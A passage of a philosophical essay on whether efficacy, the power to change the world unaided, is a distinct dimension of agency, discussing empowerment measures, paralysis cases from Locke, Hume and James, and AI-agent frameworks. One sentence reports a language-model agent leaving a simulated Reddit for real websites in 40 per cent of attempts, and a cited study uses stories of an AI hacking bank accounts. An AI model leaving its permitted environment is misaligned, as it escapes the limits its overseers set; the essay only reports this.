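The dependence on observation is more serious. Klyubin and colleagues note that a neurosurgeon might see that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive any result of this, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to your empowerment. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is. Similarly, a woman who makes a will determines who gets her house, but she won't be alive to observe it.

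Klyubin and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately because they wanted a quantity that an agent could work out from its own sensors. In one of their simulations, an agent moved around a grid with a sensor that had only 16 possible readings, so its empowerment couldn't exceed four bits. Near the source of a signal, the best sets of moves reached this limit. Twenty squares away, they reached only about 2.8 bits, because four moves didn't take the agent far enough to produce all the readings.

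To measure effects on the world, a researcher can replace the agent's observations with some other record of what happened. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the word "sensor" for whatever selects the parts of the future that count, and the score depends on that selection. Even the score of zero for unread text assumes that the text itself doesn't count as an outcome. A language model reads its own earlier words as it writes, so counting those words among its observations would put the score well above zero.

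The original definition also requires the agent to fix its whole sequence of actions in advance, but the woman pushing a box with a stick adjusts as she goes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from a broader version that lets the agent respond to what it observes along the way. That version suits efficacy better if an effect belongs to an agent partly because the agent makes the adjustments.

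Empowerment is measured in bits and has no general upper limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it on a scale from 0 to 1, with boundaries at 0.33 and 0.67 between their levels of impact. They credit the scale to Klyubin and colleagues, whose 2005 paper doesn't contain it. Converting bits to this scale therefore requires choosing a maximum to divide by. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) supplies one candidate. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions available at each of $T$ steps, empowerment can't exceed $T\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits.

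Dividing each agent's empowerment by its own maximum can rank an agent with more empowerment below one with less. A person with a perfectly reliable yes/no signal has one bit out of a possible one, and scores 1. A person who selects from 36 characters with 90 per cent accuracy can say far more, with about 4.2 bits out of a possible 5.2, but scores 0.81. Avoiding this would require dividing everyone's empowerment by the same maximum, and it isn't obvious what maximum a bacterium, a patient and a self-driving car should share.

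### Estimates for language-model agents

Empowerment can be calculated exactly for a small maze but not for the web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates it from records of what an agent read and did. The method trains a neural network to judge how well the current situation predicts a later one, first without and then with knowledge of the agent's action. The improvement shows how much information the action carried about the later situation. Because the network compares meanings instead of exact wording, two descriptions of the same situation don't count as different outcomes.

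Effective empowerment averages over the actions an agent actually chooses and leaves out the maximum, so it measures what the agent does rather than what it could do. In a small grid world, removing the instruction to reason step by step cut a model's effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, it fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits. The model still had the same moves and could make them without a human intermediary, but it used them less well. The estimate therefore also reflects planning, which Dung treats as a separate dimension.

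Song and colleagues propose the measure as an indicator of general capability, but the evidence for this is mixed. On simulated websites, models with higher empowerment generally earned higher task scores in three of four areas, the exception being shopping. One model left a simulated Reddit for real websites in 40 per cent of its attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment while it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, smaller models had higher estimated empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. These models affected what came back to them without getting closer to their goals.

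The most informative result for efficacy comes from a website where the agent had to find a username and password before it could do its work. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative value is a by-product of the approximation, since true mutual information can't be negative. Valid details gave the model access to much more of the site without changing its intelligence.

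Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses indirect influence on the beliefs, decisions and actions of others. The general definition could include such influence if the later observations included people's responses. In these experiments, the observations were game positions, web pages and command results, so a model that changed a reader's mind would get no credit for it.

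## Efficacy told apart from intention and awareness

Efficacy is separate from intention and awareness only if a being's efficacy can change while its intentions and experience stay the same. Paralysis is an obvious test, since it can take away movement while leaving the mind mostly unchanged. Philosophers discussed such cases for other purposes long before anyone scored agents on several dimensions.

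### Sitting still, trying to move and believing one has moved

In the chapter "Of Power" in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke imagines that someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in. The man wakes to find a person he has longed to see, and he gladly stays. Locke thinks he stays voluntarily, because he prefers staying to leaving, but not freely, because he couldn't leave if he preferred to. For Locke, a person is free with respect to an action only if she has the power to do it or not, whichever she prefers.

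He treats paralysis in the same way. A paralysed man who would rather sit still than move sits still voluntarily, even though he would sit there whatever he preferred. Suppose he is in a doorway and wants to keep people out. He does keep them out, but he would also block the door if he wanted to let them in. In terms of empowerment, his choice carries no information about the result. He sits there voluntarily but has no efficacy over whether the doorway is clear.

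Liberty in Locke's sense still differs from efficacy, because it concerns one action at a time. The man in the locked room can't leave, but he can knock over a chair, so he has efficacy in Dung's sense. Locke also applies liberty to thoughts, which a person can often take up or put aside as she prefers.

Matthew Stuart objects that someone who knows he is paralysed can't will to stay still, just as nobody can will to refrain from jumping over a house. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom*, Samuel Rickless replies that Locke gives no reason to suppose that the paralysed man knows. The example comes soon after the locked room, whose occupant doesn't know that he can't leave. The reply may save Locke's example, but it doesn't apply to people who know they are paralysed. Locke's definition of volition partly supports Stuart, since it says that the mind exerts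 the dominion "it takes itself to have" over part of the person. Locke also remarks that a man might prefer flying to walking, but nobody would say that he wills to fly. What people can will thus seems to depend on what they think they can do, which a long paralysis is likely to change.

Hume, in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion* (1748), considers a man whose arm or leg has just become paralysed. At first the man often tries to move the limb, and Hume says he is as conscious of a power to move it as a healthy man is, though he has no such power. Since Hume assumes that consciousness never deceives, he concludes that neither man is ever conscious of a power, and that people learn only from experience what their will can do. If they could feel the power itself, Hume argues, they would know without experience why the will moves the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver.

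The assumption that consciousness never deceives is doubtful. Perhaps the healthy man really feels his power and the paralyzed man has an illusion of it, as one person can see a dagger and another hallucinate one. But the argument still supports a more modest conclusion, that a person can't tell by introspection alone whether her arm will move. She can therefore lose the power to move it without any immediate change in what she intends.

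Hume's paralysed man soon finds out that he has failed, but a person can also fail without noticing. James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), quotes the physician Landry's 1855 report of a patient who could move his limbs but had lost the feeling in them. The patient easily touched his thumb to each of his fingers with his eyes open, but only by chance with them closed. If Landry held a limb still while the patient tried to move it without looking, he didn't notice and supposed that the limb had reached the position he intended.

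James explains such mistakes in an earlier chapter, reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology. Willing a movement and feeling the limb change position nearly always go together, so the willing tends to produce the feeling. When a healthy person's arm fails to move, she feels the resistance or the unchanged position, which corrects the mistake. People with no sensation in the limb get no such correction, and neither do amputees, many of whom can will a missing foot to move and then distinctly feel it moving.

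The case of Landry's patient comes close to a controlled experiment. His intention moves his arm when Landry lets go and fails to move it when Landry holds on, but he can't tell the two occasions apart. Efficacy is a capacity, however, and a person doesn't lose a capacity when someone holds his arm for a moment. Hume's paralysed man has lost a capacity, but his experience stays the same only until he sees or feels that the limb hasn't moved.

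### Whether agency is complete in the trying

James thought willing is complete before anything moves. When he wills to write, his hand writes. When he wills to sneeze, or wills a distant table to slide across the floor, nothing happens, but he thinks he has willed just as genuinely. Whether a movement follows depends on machinery outside the mind. In paralysis that machinery has broken, so "the volition occurs, but the hand remains as still as the table."

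Later philosophers usually make the point in terms of trying. Brian O'Shaughnessy argued that people try whenever they act intentionally, although Wittgenstein had remarked that when he raises his arm he doesn't usually try to raise it. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient's arm is still paralysed and asks her to raise it, and she does so without difficulty. The doctor can truly say that she tried and succeeded. But his doubts made no difference to what she did, so she would have been trying even if nobody had doubted her. The same reasoning applies to other intentional actions, although it would often be misleading to mention that the person tried.

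Jennifer Hornsby, in *Actions* (1980), identified the action with the trying. On her view, when a woman raises her arm, her trying occurs inside her body and causes her muscles to contract and her arm to rise. Davidson had said that we never do more than move our bodies, but Hornsby counts even the body's movement as a result of what we do. If she is right, a newly paralysed woman who tries to raise her arm may do everything she used to do when she raised it.

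Efficacy still matters to agency on Hornsby's view, because she doesn't count every attempt as an action. An attempt to move one's arm is an action only if it causes a movement, much as firing a gun is a killing only if someone dies. The marksman does nothing extra when someone dies, but whether he has killed depends on what happens after he fires. O'Shaughnessy treats the movement as part of the action, so for him an attempt that moves nothing is missing part of a successful action. Both can say that the paralysed woman contributes all she can and still deny that she has performed the action she attempted.

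The argument from people who can't tell whether they have moved also has a gap, because two things can seem the same and still differ inside, as a wax pear and a real one do. For Landry's patient, we have a further reason to think that the same thing happened in him on both occasions, because the only obstacle was a hand gripping his limb. Paralysis varies more, since an injury that cuts the route from the brain to the muscles may leave the trying unchanged, but damage to the parts of the brain that prepare movements may change it.

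Trying also isn't the same as feeling effort. In the nineteenth century, Wilhelm Wundt held that people feel the signal going out to their muscles, citing patients who feel great effort when moving a half-paralysed limb. David Ferrier replied that such patients are exerting other muscles. For example, a patient paralysed on one side who tries to close the affected fist will unknowingly close the healthy one. Ferrier also asked readers to hold out a forefinger as if to pull a trigger and make believe they were pulling it. They would feel effort but would also be holding their breath, and the feeling would disappear if they kept breathing normally.

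James accepts this explanation. He also quotes the physician Charlton Bastian, who reported that a man with completely paralysed legs feels only powerlessness when he wills them to move. If James and Ferrier are right, someone who couldn't contract any muscle would have no feeling of exertion. She might still try in James's sense, by fixing her attention on the idea of the movement and consenting to it. But James concedes that many people say they cannot will a table to move, because they know it won't move. He suspects that a sense of impotence turns willing into wishing.

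Rogers Albritton, in his 1985 address "Freedom of Will and Freedom of Action", argued that paralysis does not make the will any less free. Someone in chains may be determined to walk away. She cannot do what she wills, but her willing is not defective, and the same is true if her legs are paralysed. Locke would have objected to the wording, because he thought freedom belongs to agents and that asking whether the will is free is like asking whether virtue is square. But he and Albritton agree that a person can will something without being able to do it.

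Albritton's argument is about the will, so it doesn't show whether paralysis diminishes agency as a whole. Dung can accept the argument because, on his account, the paralysed woman keeps her high score for acting for reasons and only her efficacy falls. The two would disagree only if agency consisted entirely in having a free will.

### Agency as a power to bring about change

In *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), John Hyman takes an agent to be whatever causes a change, whether it is acid dissolving a metal or a person boiling water. He rejects the idea that agency is essentially mental, and separates this physical agency from psychological agency, which involves desires and intentions. He also distinguishes an ethical dimension, concerned with whether people act voluntarily, from an intellectual one, concerned with reasons and knowledge. He thinks modern theories of the will have conflated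 all four.

On Hyman's view, we don't need a single verdict on someone who intends to move but can't. She has psychological agency but has lost much of her physical agency, while an acid has physical agency but no psychology. This is a good reason to separate power from intention, but it doesn't quite support efficacy as Dung defines it. A robot that moves at random has physical agency in Hyman's sense but no efficacy in Dung's, because it has no goals. Physical agency also has no special connection with whether other people mediate an effect.

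Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), ties agency more closely to the body. She argues that agents, including many animals, settle what happens at the moment they act. This is a two-way power, like Locke's liberty, because an agent who can raise her arm can also refrain from raising it. Steward's conception of an agent includes the ability to move at least some parts of one's body, along with some form of subjectivity and simple mental states such as wanting. Taken strictly, this implies that a person who can move nothing is not currently an agent in the full sense, however much she wants and intends. Dung's view is milder, because on his account a low score on efficacy does not lower the scores on the other dimensions.

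Other philosophers who see agency as a power to start something could judge the paralysed person differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them think an agent can initiate an action spontaneously, for no reason and without prior intention, and some appeal to uncaused mental acts of the will. If the power is to initiate an act of will, paralysis needn't affect it. Calling agency a power therefore doesn't settle the case, because it leaves open what the agent must have the power to produce.

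In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that being an agent requires being both autonomous and efficacious. An agent is efficacious when she brings about what she meant to. Willing an end involves making oneself the cause of it, so a person who wills an end must also take the necessary means.

This can't mean that every failure stops someone from being an agent, since everyone fails at times. Korsgaard holds that efficacy is a standard internal to action. A house that lets in the rain is still a house, but a defective one, and an action that fails is defective in a similar way. A newly paralysed woman who tries to reach a glass therefore acts defectively, if she acts at all. Once she knows that she can't reach it, she can't seriously make reaching it her end, but she can make getting a drink her end and ask someone for help.

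If the helper brings the glass, she has succeeded in what she set out to do. Korsgaard's argument makes success matter to agency, but it doesn't require an agent to succeed without mediation, so it doesn't support the part of Dung's definition that excludes acting through other people.

The standard causal theory creates a different problem for Dung's verdict. It requires that an agent's mental states be able to cause certain events. If those events are bodily movements, a person who can't move at all loses her capacity for intentional action along with her efficacy. Dung avoids this because his test for acting for reasons concerns only beliefs and reflection, which paralysis needn't affect. But reflecting on reasons to get up isn't the same as getting up for those reasons, so it would help Dung if there were something a motionless person could do.

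### Silent calculation

Mental actions are the best candidates. Suppose a woman multiplies 17 by 6 in her head. She works out that ten sixes are 60 and seven sixes are 42, then adds them to get 102. She does this intentionally, perhaps for a good reason, such as checking a bill. She could do the same if she were completely paralysed.

Locke would count this as action, because he recognised both thinking and motion as kinds of action. He also saw that control over thoughts has limits. A man on the rack, for example, can't put aside the idea of pain. Hume adds that people have more of this control in health than in sickness, in the morning than in the evening, and before a full meal than after one. James regarded the control of attention as the core of all willing. In his account, a person who faces a difficult choice has to keep an unwelcome idea in mind, and any bodily movement then follows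 without further effort of will.

Galen Strawson has argued that people do much less of their thinking than they suppose. They can set themselves to a problem and bring their attention back when it wanders, but the thoughts then simply come. He is partly right, since the woman doesn't choose for 42 to occur to her, and there may be little she can do if it doesn't. But she chooses how to break up the sum, keeps track of where she is and starts again if she loses a number. Walking is likewise something people do, even though it depends on many adjustments that nobody makes deliberately.

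If silent calculation is an action, a person can act for reasons without moving, but it doesn't follow that she has efficacy. Dung describes efficacy in terms of affecting the surrounding world and controlling a physical or virtual environment, and he says observers can typically tell how efficacious a system is from its overt behaviour. Doing a sum in her head doesn't change her surroundings or produce any behaviour that an observer could see.

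Dung can give a videogame AI low efficacy for changing a virtual world without giving any to a woman for playing both sides of a chess game in her imagination. The virtual world is separate from the AI and can respond in ways the AI didn't choose, whereas the imagined board has no position apart from the one she keeps in mind. If changes to the imagined board counted, any goal-directed system that merely updates its own memory would also have efficacy, such as a chess program that searches for moves and never displays one.

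This holds even though calculation presumably involves activity in the brain, which is part of the physical world. That activity is how the calculation takes place, not a further effect of it. The activity can have a further effect if equipment responds to it, as in experiments with aware but paralysed people.

Some mental actions affect the body without any equipment. James describes a man who could make himself sweat by imagining himself on the edge of a precipice, and a student who could shed tears by imagining a dentist's chair in front of a bright window. He also says that people with insomnia can send themselves to sleep by imagining a verse of poetry spelled out slowly, letter by letter. The person produces these effects deliberately and without anyone else's help, so they seem to meet Dung's definition if the body counts as part of the world. Even someone who couldn't move a muscle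 at will might then have a little efficacy, although it would be limited almost entirely to her own body.

### Awareness without efficacy, and the reverse

Dung defines efficacy independently of awareness. He wants to keep disputes about consciousness out of judgements about agency, and he also thinks that a concept of agency should help explain things in its own right. Defined this way, the concept can describe cognitive differences between kinds of animals, or between AI systems, that do not follow differences in consciousness.

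These are reasons for defining agency separately from awareness, but they don't show that anything actually has agency without awareness. Dung's account allows for a being that scores as high as possible on every dimension of agency and experiences nothing, but he leaves open whether the laws of nature permit such a being. The link between consciousness and acting for reasons is particularly contentious. Philosophers have often thought that a person owns her reasons partly because she can call them consciously to mind. Dung requires only the ability to represent and evaluate reasons, and he admits that it is controversial whether this can happen without consciousness.

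In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines creatures that have awareness without any power to act. His "weather watchers" are intelligent beings who live rooted to the ground on another planet and are very interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs, emotions and desires. They may hope that it will rain and be disappointed when it doesn't. But they lack the physical equipment for any behaviour and have no dispositions to behave.

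Strawson introduces the weather watchers to challenge theories that explain the mind in terms of behaviour. Someone who holds such a theory will deny that the weather watchers have desires, because on that view wanting rain involves being disposed to do something about it if one can. Strawson thinks their feelings about the weather are enough for desire. I find his description coherent, at least as far as hopes and disappointments go. But it can't persuade someone who thinks desire is essentially a disposition to act, and observation can't settle the disagreement because the weather watchers are imaginary.

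Efficacy without awareness is easier to find if bacteria have no experience, since they have a minimal degree of efficacy by Dung's standards. But bacteria differ from people in so many ways that we learn little about what awareness contributes by comparing them. A person who acts sometimes with awareness and sometimes without it would be a better case.

Sleepwalkers may have efficacy without awareness. In 1987, Kenneth Parks drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home in Ontario and killed his mother-in-law. The jury accepted that he had been sleepwalking and acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992. If the jury was right, he had no ordinary awareness of what he was doing, yet he made the constant corrections that driving requires and killed someone without any other agent's mediation. But the acquittal doesn't establish that he experienced nothing.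 Some sleepwalkers later report dreamlike experiences, so they may be aware of something other than what they are doing.

James discusses a similar difficulty in cases described by Alfred Binet and Charles Féré. Some patients with what doctors then called hysteria could write accurately with their eyes closed and without feeling the writing, and many didn't know when the writing started or stopped. They seemed to act skilfully and effectively without awareness, but James agreed with Binet that they still had the sensations, in a part of consciousness split off from the rest. Whether or not he was right, a patient who can't report an experience may still have had it. Such cases support Dung's decision to keep consciousness out of the definition, because an observer can see the writing but can't tell whether anyone felt it.

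### How far they come apart

Real people become paralysed and stay aware, so the evidence that efficacy can fall while awareness remains is strong and doesn't depend on weather watchers. It is harder to keep intention fixed. A paralysed person's beliefs, values and ability to weigh reasons can all survive, but her particular intentions are likely to change once she knows what she can't do. She may stop intending to walk to the window and start intending to ask someone to open it. Dung's dimension measures how well she acts for reasons, and she still does that as well as before, so her efficacy can fall while her intentional agency stays the same.

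Directness can also stay the same while intention and awareness differ. A cat, a sleepwalker and a woman who is wide awake may each push open the same door. They are equally direct in producing this effect because nobody else has to act for them, though they probably differ in awareness and in whether they act for reasons. These comparisons hold only one effect fixed. The woman can do many things that the cat can't, partly because she can form intentions that the cat can't, so differences in intention will usually bring differences in reach.

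However, Dung does not credit the wind with efficacy when it opens the door, because he requires at least minimal goal-directedness. He reasons that real independence from outside control involves having goals of one's own. Efficacy can therefore vary independently of awareness and of acting for reasons, but it still depends on having goals.

Goals and efficacy are more closely connected than Dung allows, because he identifies minimal goals through behaviour. He says, for example, that ascribing goals to a table makes no sense because a table doesn't move. A person who can't move at all doesn't visibly seek anything either. If that meant she had no goals, she would score zero on every dimension, so paralysis would have removed all her agency instead of only her efficacy.

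Dung could avoid this by counting what she would do if she could control her body. She would reach for the glass, and around anything in the way. He could also appeal to his more demanding kind of goal-directedness, which involves comparing possible actions by their expected results. She can still compare actions when she can't carry out any of them. With either change, she could still have goals even if her efficacy were zero.

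The first change doesn't help the weather watchers, because they have no dispositions to behave and no body they could start to control. The second helps only if they can represent actions as well as weather. Otherwise Dung has to say they are not agents at all, however much they think about the rain and hope for it.

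## Whether efficacy belongs to the agent or to its circumstances

A person's efficacy can fall while her mind stays the same, but so can her bank balance, and nobody counts wealth as a dimension of agency. The case for including efficacy therefore needs three claims:

1. Two beings can be alike in their goals, reasons and awareness and still differ in what they can bring about unaided.
2. This difference lies in the beings themselves and not merely in their situations.
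3. No other dimension of agency already records it.

The case of the newly paralysed woman who keeps her goals and reasons is enough to establish the opening claim. Whether efficacy is more like planning or wealth depends on the other two cases.

### Ability and opportunity

A pianist on a train can't play a sonata, because there is no piano. She still knows how to play and her fingers still work, so philosophers say she has the general ability to play but lacks the opportunity. In *Causes, Laws, and Free Will* (2013), Kadri Vihvelin similarly distinguishes narrow from wide abilities. Someone has the narrow ability to do something if she has the skill and the physical and mental capacity to use it. She has the wide ability if she also has the means and the opportunity.

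To find out whether an agent lacks the ability or the opportunity to act, we can leave her as she is and change her surroundings. If a pianist has no piano, she can play once we give her one. If she had broken both wrists, the piano wouldn't help until they healed.

Dung calls efficacy an ability to affect the world but doesn't specify which kind of ability he means. Suppose a kidnapper ties a woman up so tightly that she can move only her eyes. For now, she can do no more than a woman with locked-in syndrome. If efficacy is a wide ability, both women have lost it. If it is a narrow ability, the captive still has all of hers, because cutting the ropes would be enough to let her act again, while the patient has lost nearly all of hers.

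The narrow reading suits an agency profile better. It would be odd to think that a captive becomes less of an agent whenever someone ties her up. When people say that she has lost her agency, they seem to mean that she can't exercise it.

Suppose a company runs two copies of the same language model. One copy's output goes to a reader, while the other's goes to a program that runs any commands in it. Only the second copy can book a flight. But if an engineer connects the first copy to the same program, it can book flights too, without being retrained. By the pianist test, it had the narrow ability all along and lacked only the opportunity. This assumes that the model has already learned to use tools. A model that can't write a usable command lacks the ability itself, like someone who has a piano but can't play it.

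Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly write that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and the tools developers attach to it. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars, though the same model could do either job.

Neither reading supports both of Dung's verdicts. If efficacy is a narrow ability, the patient lacks it but the text-only model may have it. If it is a wide ability, the patient and the model both lack it, but the captive does too. Dung could keep both verdicts by counting an AI system's tools as part of the system, as a woman's arms are part of her. The text-only copy would then be a smaller system than the copy that books flights, and the difference in efficacy would lie in the systems themselves. But he would need to explain why tools belong to a model the way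 arms belong to a person.

For ordinary purposes, a stroke that paralyses the patient is plausibly a change in her rather than in her circumstances, because she takes her body into every situation and an injury to it is an injury to her. It would be a change in her circumstances if the agent were only a mind or a will. The pianist test gives a less clear result for paralysis, however. A brain-computer interface may let a paralysed woman move a cursor without repairing any nerves. She has lost the ability to raise her arm, but in her ability to move the cursor she may be like the pianist on the train.

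What we count as an agent's own ability therefore depends on which circumstances we consider. Let $e(a,c)$ be how much agent $a$ can bring about unaided in circumstances $c$. One could then score the agent by averaging over many circumstances:

$$E(a) = \sum_c w(c)\, e(a,c), \qquad \sum_c w(c) = 1.$$

The weight $w(c)$ reflects how much each set of circumstances should count. Being tied up barely affects a woman's average because it is one rare situation among many, whereas paralysis lowers her average a great deal because it limits her in nearly every situation people normally encounter.

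For humans, the weights can roughly follow how people live, so brain-computer interfaces would get little weight because most people don't have one. But a language model has no normal circumstances except the ones developers and users choose for it. Its score is zero if we give all the weight to chat windows, and may be high if most of the weight goes to settings with tools.

Efficacy could depend on an agent's surroundings and still be a property of the agent. In "A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions" (2003), Jennifer McKitrick argues that some powers depend on things outside whatever has them. A key has the power to open a certain door, and it loses that power if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. Until then, the power belongs to the key.

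Some differences in efficacy therefore lie in the beings themselves, and others lie in their circumstances. A healthy woman and a paralysed woman in the same room differ in what they themselves can do, while two copies of a model with different connections differ only in their situations. Other dimensions of agency are less sensitive to circumstances, though not immune to them. Access to a booking program doesn't teach a model to weigh reasons. But Dung remarks that a chatbot that can't carry knowledge from one conversation to the next is severely limited in long-term planning, and an engineer could ease that limit by giving it a file for notes.

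### The case for a relational account

On relational accounts, agency consists in how something is connected with other things or people, so it may be a mistake to look for it inside individual agents. The sociologist Bruno Latour counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, including a hammer or a door closer. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle instead connect agency with social accountability. They think that something's status as an agent emerges from interactions in which people treat it as answerable for what it does, and that this status can vary with the observer and the setting.

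They object to scoring individual AI systems, an approach that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take, as do Chan and colleagues. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured" and that it isn't useful to speak of having more or less of it.

The best argument for a relational view is that nobody acts unaided. Timaite and Castelle compare a person who walks, a person who drives a car and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed. All three may reach the same place, but control and accountability are divided differently each time. If the self-driving car hits someone, we want to know how the passenger, the car and the company each contributed and who has to answer for it, which we couldn't learn from a score for the passenger alone.

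The anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers other people's praise and blame, and the rights and duties that go with an action. Timaite and Castelle apply this framework to six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six include control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any kind of accountability.

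A relational view also explains why tools make such a difference to a model, since efficacy that depends on a model's surroundings should change when they do. The social version of this view has some experimental support too. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read stories in which a user and an AI system together cause losses by hacking bank accounts. When the user and the AI swapped roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both performed the same action. Their judgements therefore depended on who acted as well as on what was done.

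But attributions can be mistaken. Doctors have sometimes thought paralysed patients were unconscious when the patients were awake and thinking. Such a patient is an agent even before a nurse notices her answering questions with her eyes. Timaite and Castelle could reply that they want to explain how people come to treat something as an agent, which is an empirical question. That is worth explaining, but Dung asks a different question, and the two answers needn't conflict.

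Latour's version doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but it has a similar problem. Imagine two towns install the same flood-warning program and receive the same warning. One town evacuates, while in the other nobody reads the message. If agency is making a difference, the program is an agent in the first town but not in the second, although it did the same thing in both. This describes the program's influence well, but we learn little about the program itself. Timaite and Castelle also reject this approach, because they think it neglects power and accountability.

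A relation also depends on the things it connects. A pocket calculator could not book a flight even if it were connected to the booking program, so the model's success depends partly on what the model can do. Relational accounts are much less convincing about other dimensions of agency, since a woman who works out a sum in silence is acting for a reason whether or not anybody notices. They give good reason to treat efficacy, but not all of agency, as partly relational.

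Timaite and Castelle also have a practical concern that companies may call their models agents to deflect blame. Chan and colleagues share this concern but draw the opposite conclusion. They say that ascribing agency to a system does not take moral responsibility away from people, and that denying such agency altogether would make it harder to notice when we are giving up our own.

### Whether autonomy already covers it

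Even if efficacy belongs at least partly to the agent, it may not need its own dimension. The obvious alternative is to treat it as part of autonomy, because Dung defines both by the absence of outside intervention.

For Chan and colleagues, autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. They point out that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so the robots are autonomous without having agency. But this example doesn't separate autonomy from directness, because a robot that welds a car door affects the door without anyone's mediation. The robot seems instead to lack any freedom in how it does the job.

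Dung holds that starting without help and taking effect without help are conceptually independent, and systems with every combination of the two are easy to describe. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, arrange AI systems for regulated settings, such as public offices, by how much they do without human involvement and by what they can perceive and affect. They call these autonomy and agency, although the latter is closer to what Dung means by efficacy. Their four illustrations fit a two-by-two table:

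| | Someone else must act on the output | The system makes the change itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts only when prompted** | A model summarises a document, and the user copies the summary into another system | A program updates a database record when an official tells it to |
| **Starts its own activity** | A monitor scans new legislation and posts briefings for staff | A system carries out every step of a contract filing, including the entries in official records |

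Safin and Balta call the prompted program a "Supertool" and the self-starting one an "Autonomous Monitor". The monitor posts its briefings unaided, so it belongs in the left-hand column only with respect to the organisation's response to the new laws.

These two systems show that efficacy can change the results of Dung's comparison rule. Suppose they match on goal-directedness, planning and acting for reasons. Without efficacy as a dimension, the monitor would have more agency, because it leads on autonomy and trails on nothing. With efficacy included, the Supertool leads on efficacy and the monitor on autonomy, so neither has more agency. If efficacy always rose and fell with autonomy, adding it could never change a ranking in this way.

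Carro and Lagnado's experiments also suggest that people distinguish acting directly from acting autonomously. In one study of about 160 people, the AI hacked the bank accounts itself in every version of the story, but the researchers varied who chose the goal and the method. Participants rated how far each party caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| What the user and the AI decided | User | AI |
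|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 82 | 62 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the method | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose the goal and the method | 48 | 78 |

When the AI only followed instructions, participants saw the user as the main cause, even though the AI took the money. This changed when the AI chose the method, but having it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Carro and Lagnado deliberately kept the AI's efficacy constant, so the results can't show how people would have judged an AI that needed a human to carry out the theft.

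Supervision is harder to classify. Suppose a system prepares a payment and must wait for an official's approval. Safin and Balta would treat this as a limit on autonomy. For them, whether someone can reverse the payment is a matter of agency and doesn't depend on who authorised it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat oversight as part of autonomy. A system with what they call partial autonomy can do a range of tasks, but a person must stay engaged and be ready to take over at any time.

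Dung, however, uses supervision to set his levels of efficacy, and his definition of autonomy seems to cover supervision too, so the same supervisor could lower a system's scores on both. When an official must approve a single payment, the approval limits efficacy, because it comes after the system has prepared the payment and before the money moves. In a longer task, though, the system may also need approval for one step before it can begin the next, so the approval may limit its autonomy as well, even though the two dimensions are distinct.

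In practice, greater autonomy may even come with less efficacy. Safin and Balta argue that designers should restrict what a more autonomous system can do, because people who are less involved have fewer chances to correct mistakes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly think full autonomy is undesirable unless, among other things, a system's efficacy is wholly contained. If designers take this advice, the most autonomous systems will often be the ones least able to affect the world. Although this pattern would result from cautious design, it would be strange if autonomy and efficacy were the same property.

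### How other frameworks divide the ground

Recent frameworks for AI agents often separate a system's effects from its autonomy, but they don't always define effects by how directly the system acts. Safin and Balta rank a system that can search a database of court cases above one that works only from the text it receives, although neither can change any record. Their two highest levels differ in how hard it is to undo what the system does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix mostly measures how consequential the effects are. There is therefore more agreement on treating effects as a separate dimension than on defining that dimension as Dung defines efficacy.

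Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, also lists autonomy separately from a system's interaction with its environment. Bent requires any agent to have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, which excludes basic chatbots, whereas on Dung's account a chatbot can be an agent with no efficacy. But Bent also equates one framework's directness of impact with another's "independent execution", and describes both as concerned with autonomous goal achievement. That is close to Chan and colleagues' view that directness and autonomy largely coincide.

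Chai and Railton have no separate dimension for effects. They describe an agent as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency, and their dimensions are capacities such as representing the environment, forming expectations and learning from results. Taking away a system's tools would leave much of this profile unchanged, at least at first. But they also think agents learn by acting and checking the outcome against what they expected. A system that can't act loses that feedback, so low efficacy may eventually limit its learning, which Dung counts towards autonomy.

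### Dung's argument from usefulness

Dung claims that the usefulness of the account justifies its five dimensions, and he offers two readings of this claim. On a metaphysical reading, the account is meant to capture the nature of agency, and its usefulness is evidence that it does. On a pragmatic reading, we only want a useful concept, whether or not it matches some independent fact.

He lists six virtues for an account of agency. It should allow for agents with different origins and agents made of different materials. It should also give agency an explanatory role of its own, stay faithful to established usage, produce definite verdicts and convey a lot about how agents differ. But these are virtues of the whole account, so it could have all six even if one dimension contributed very little.

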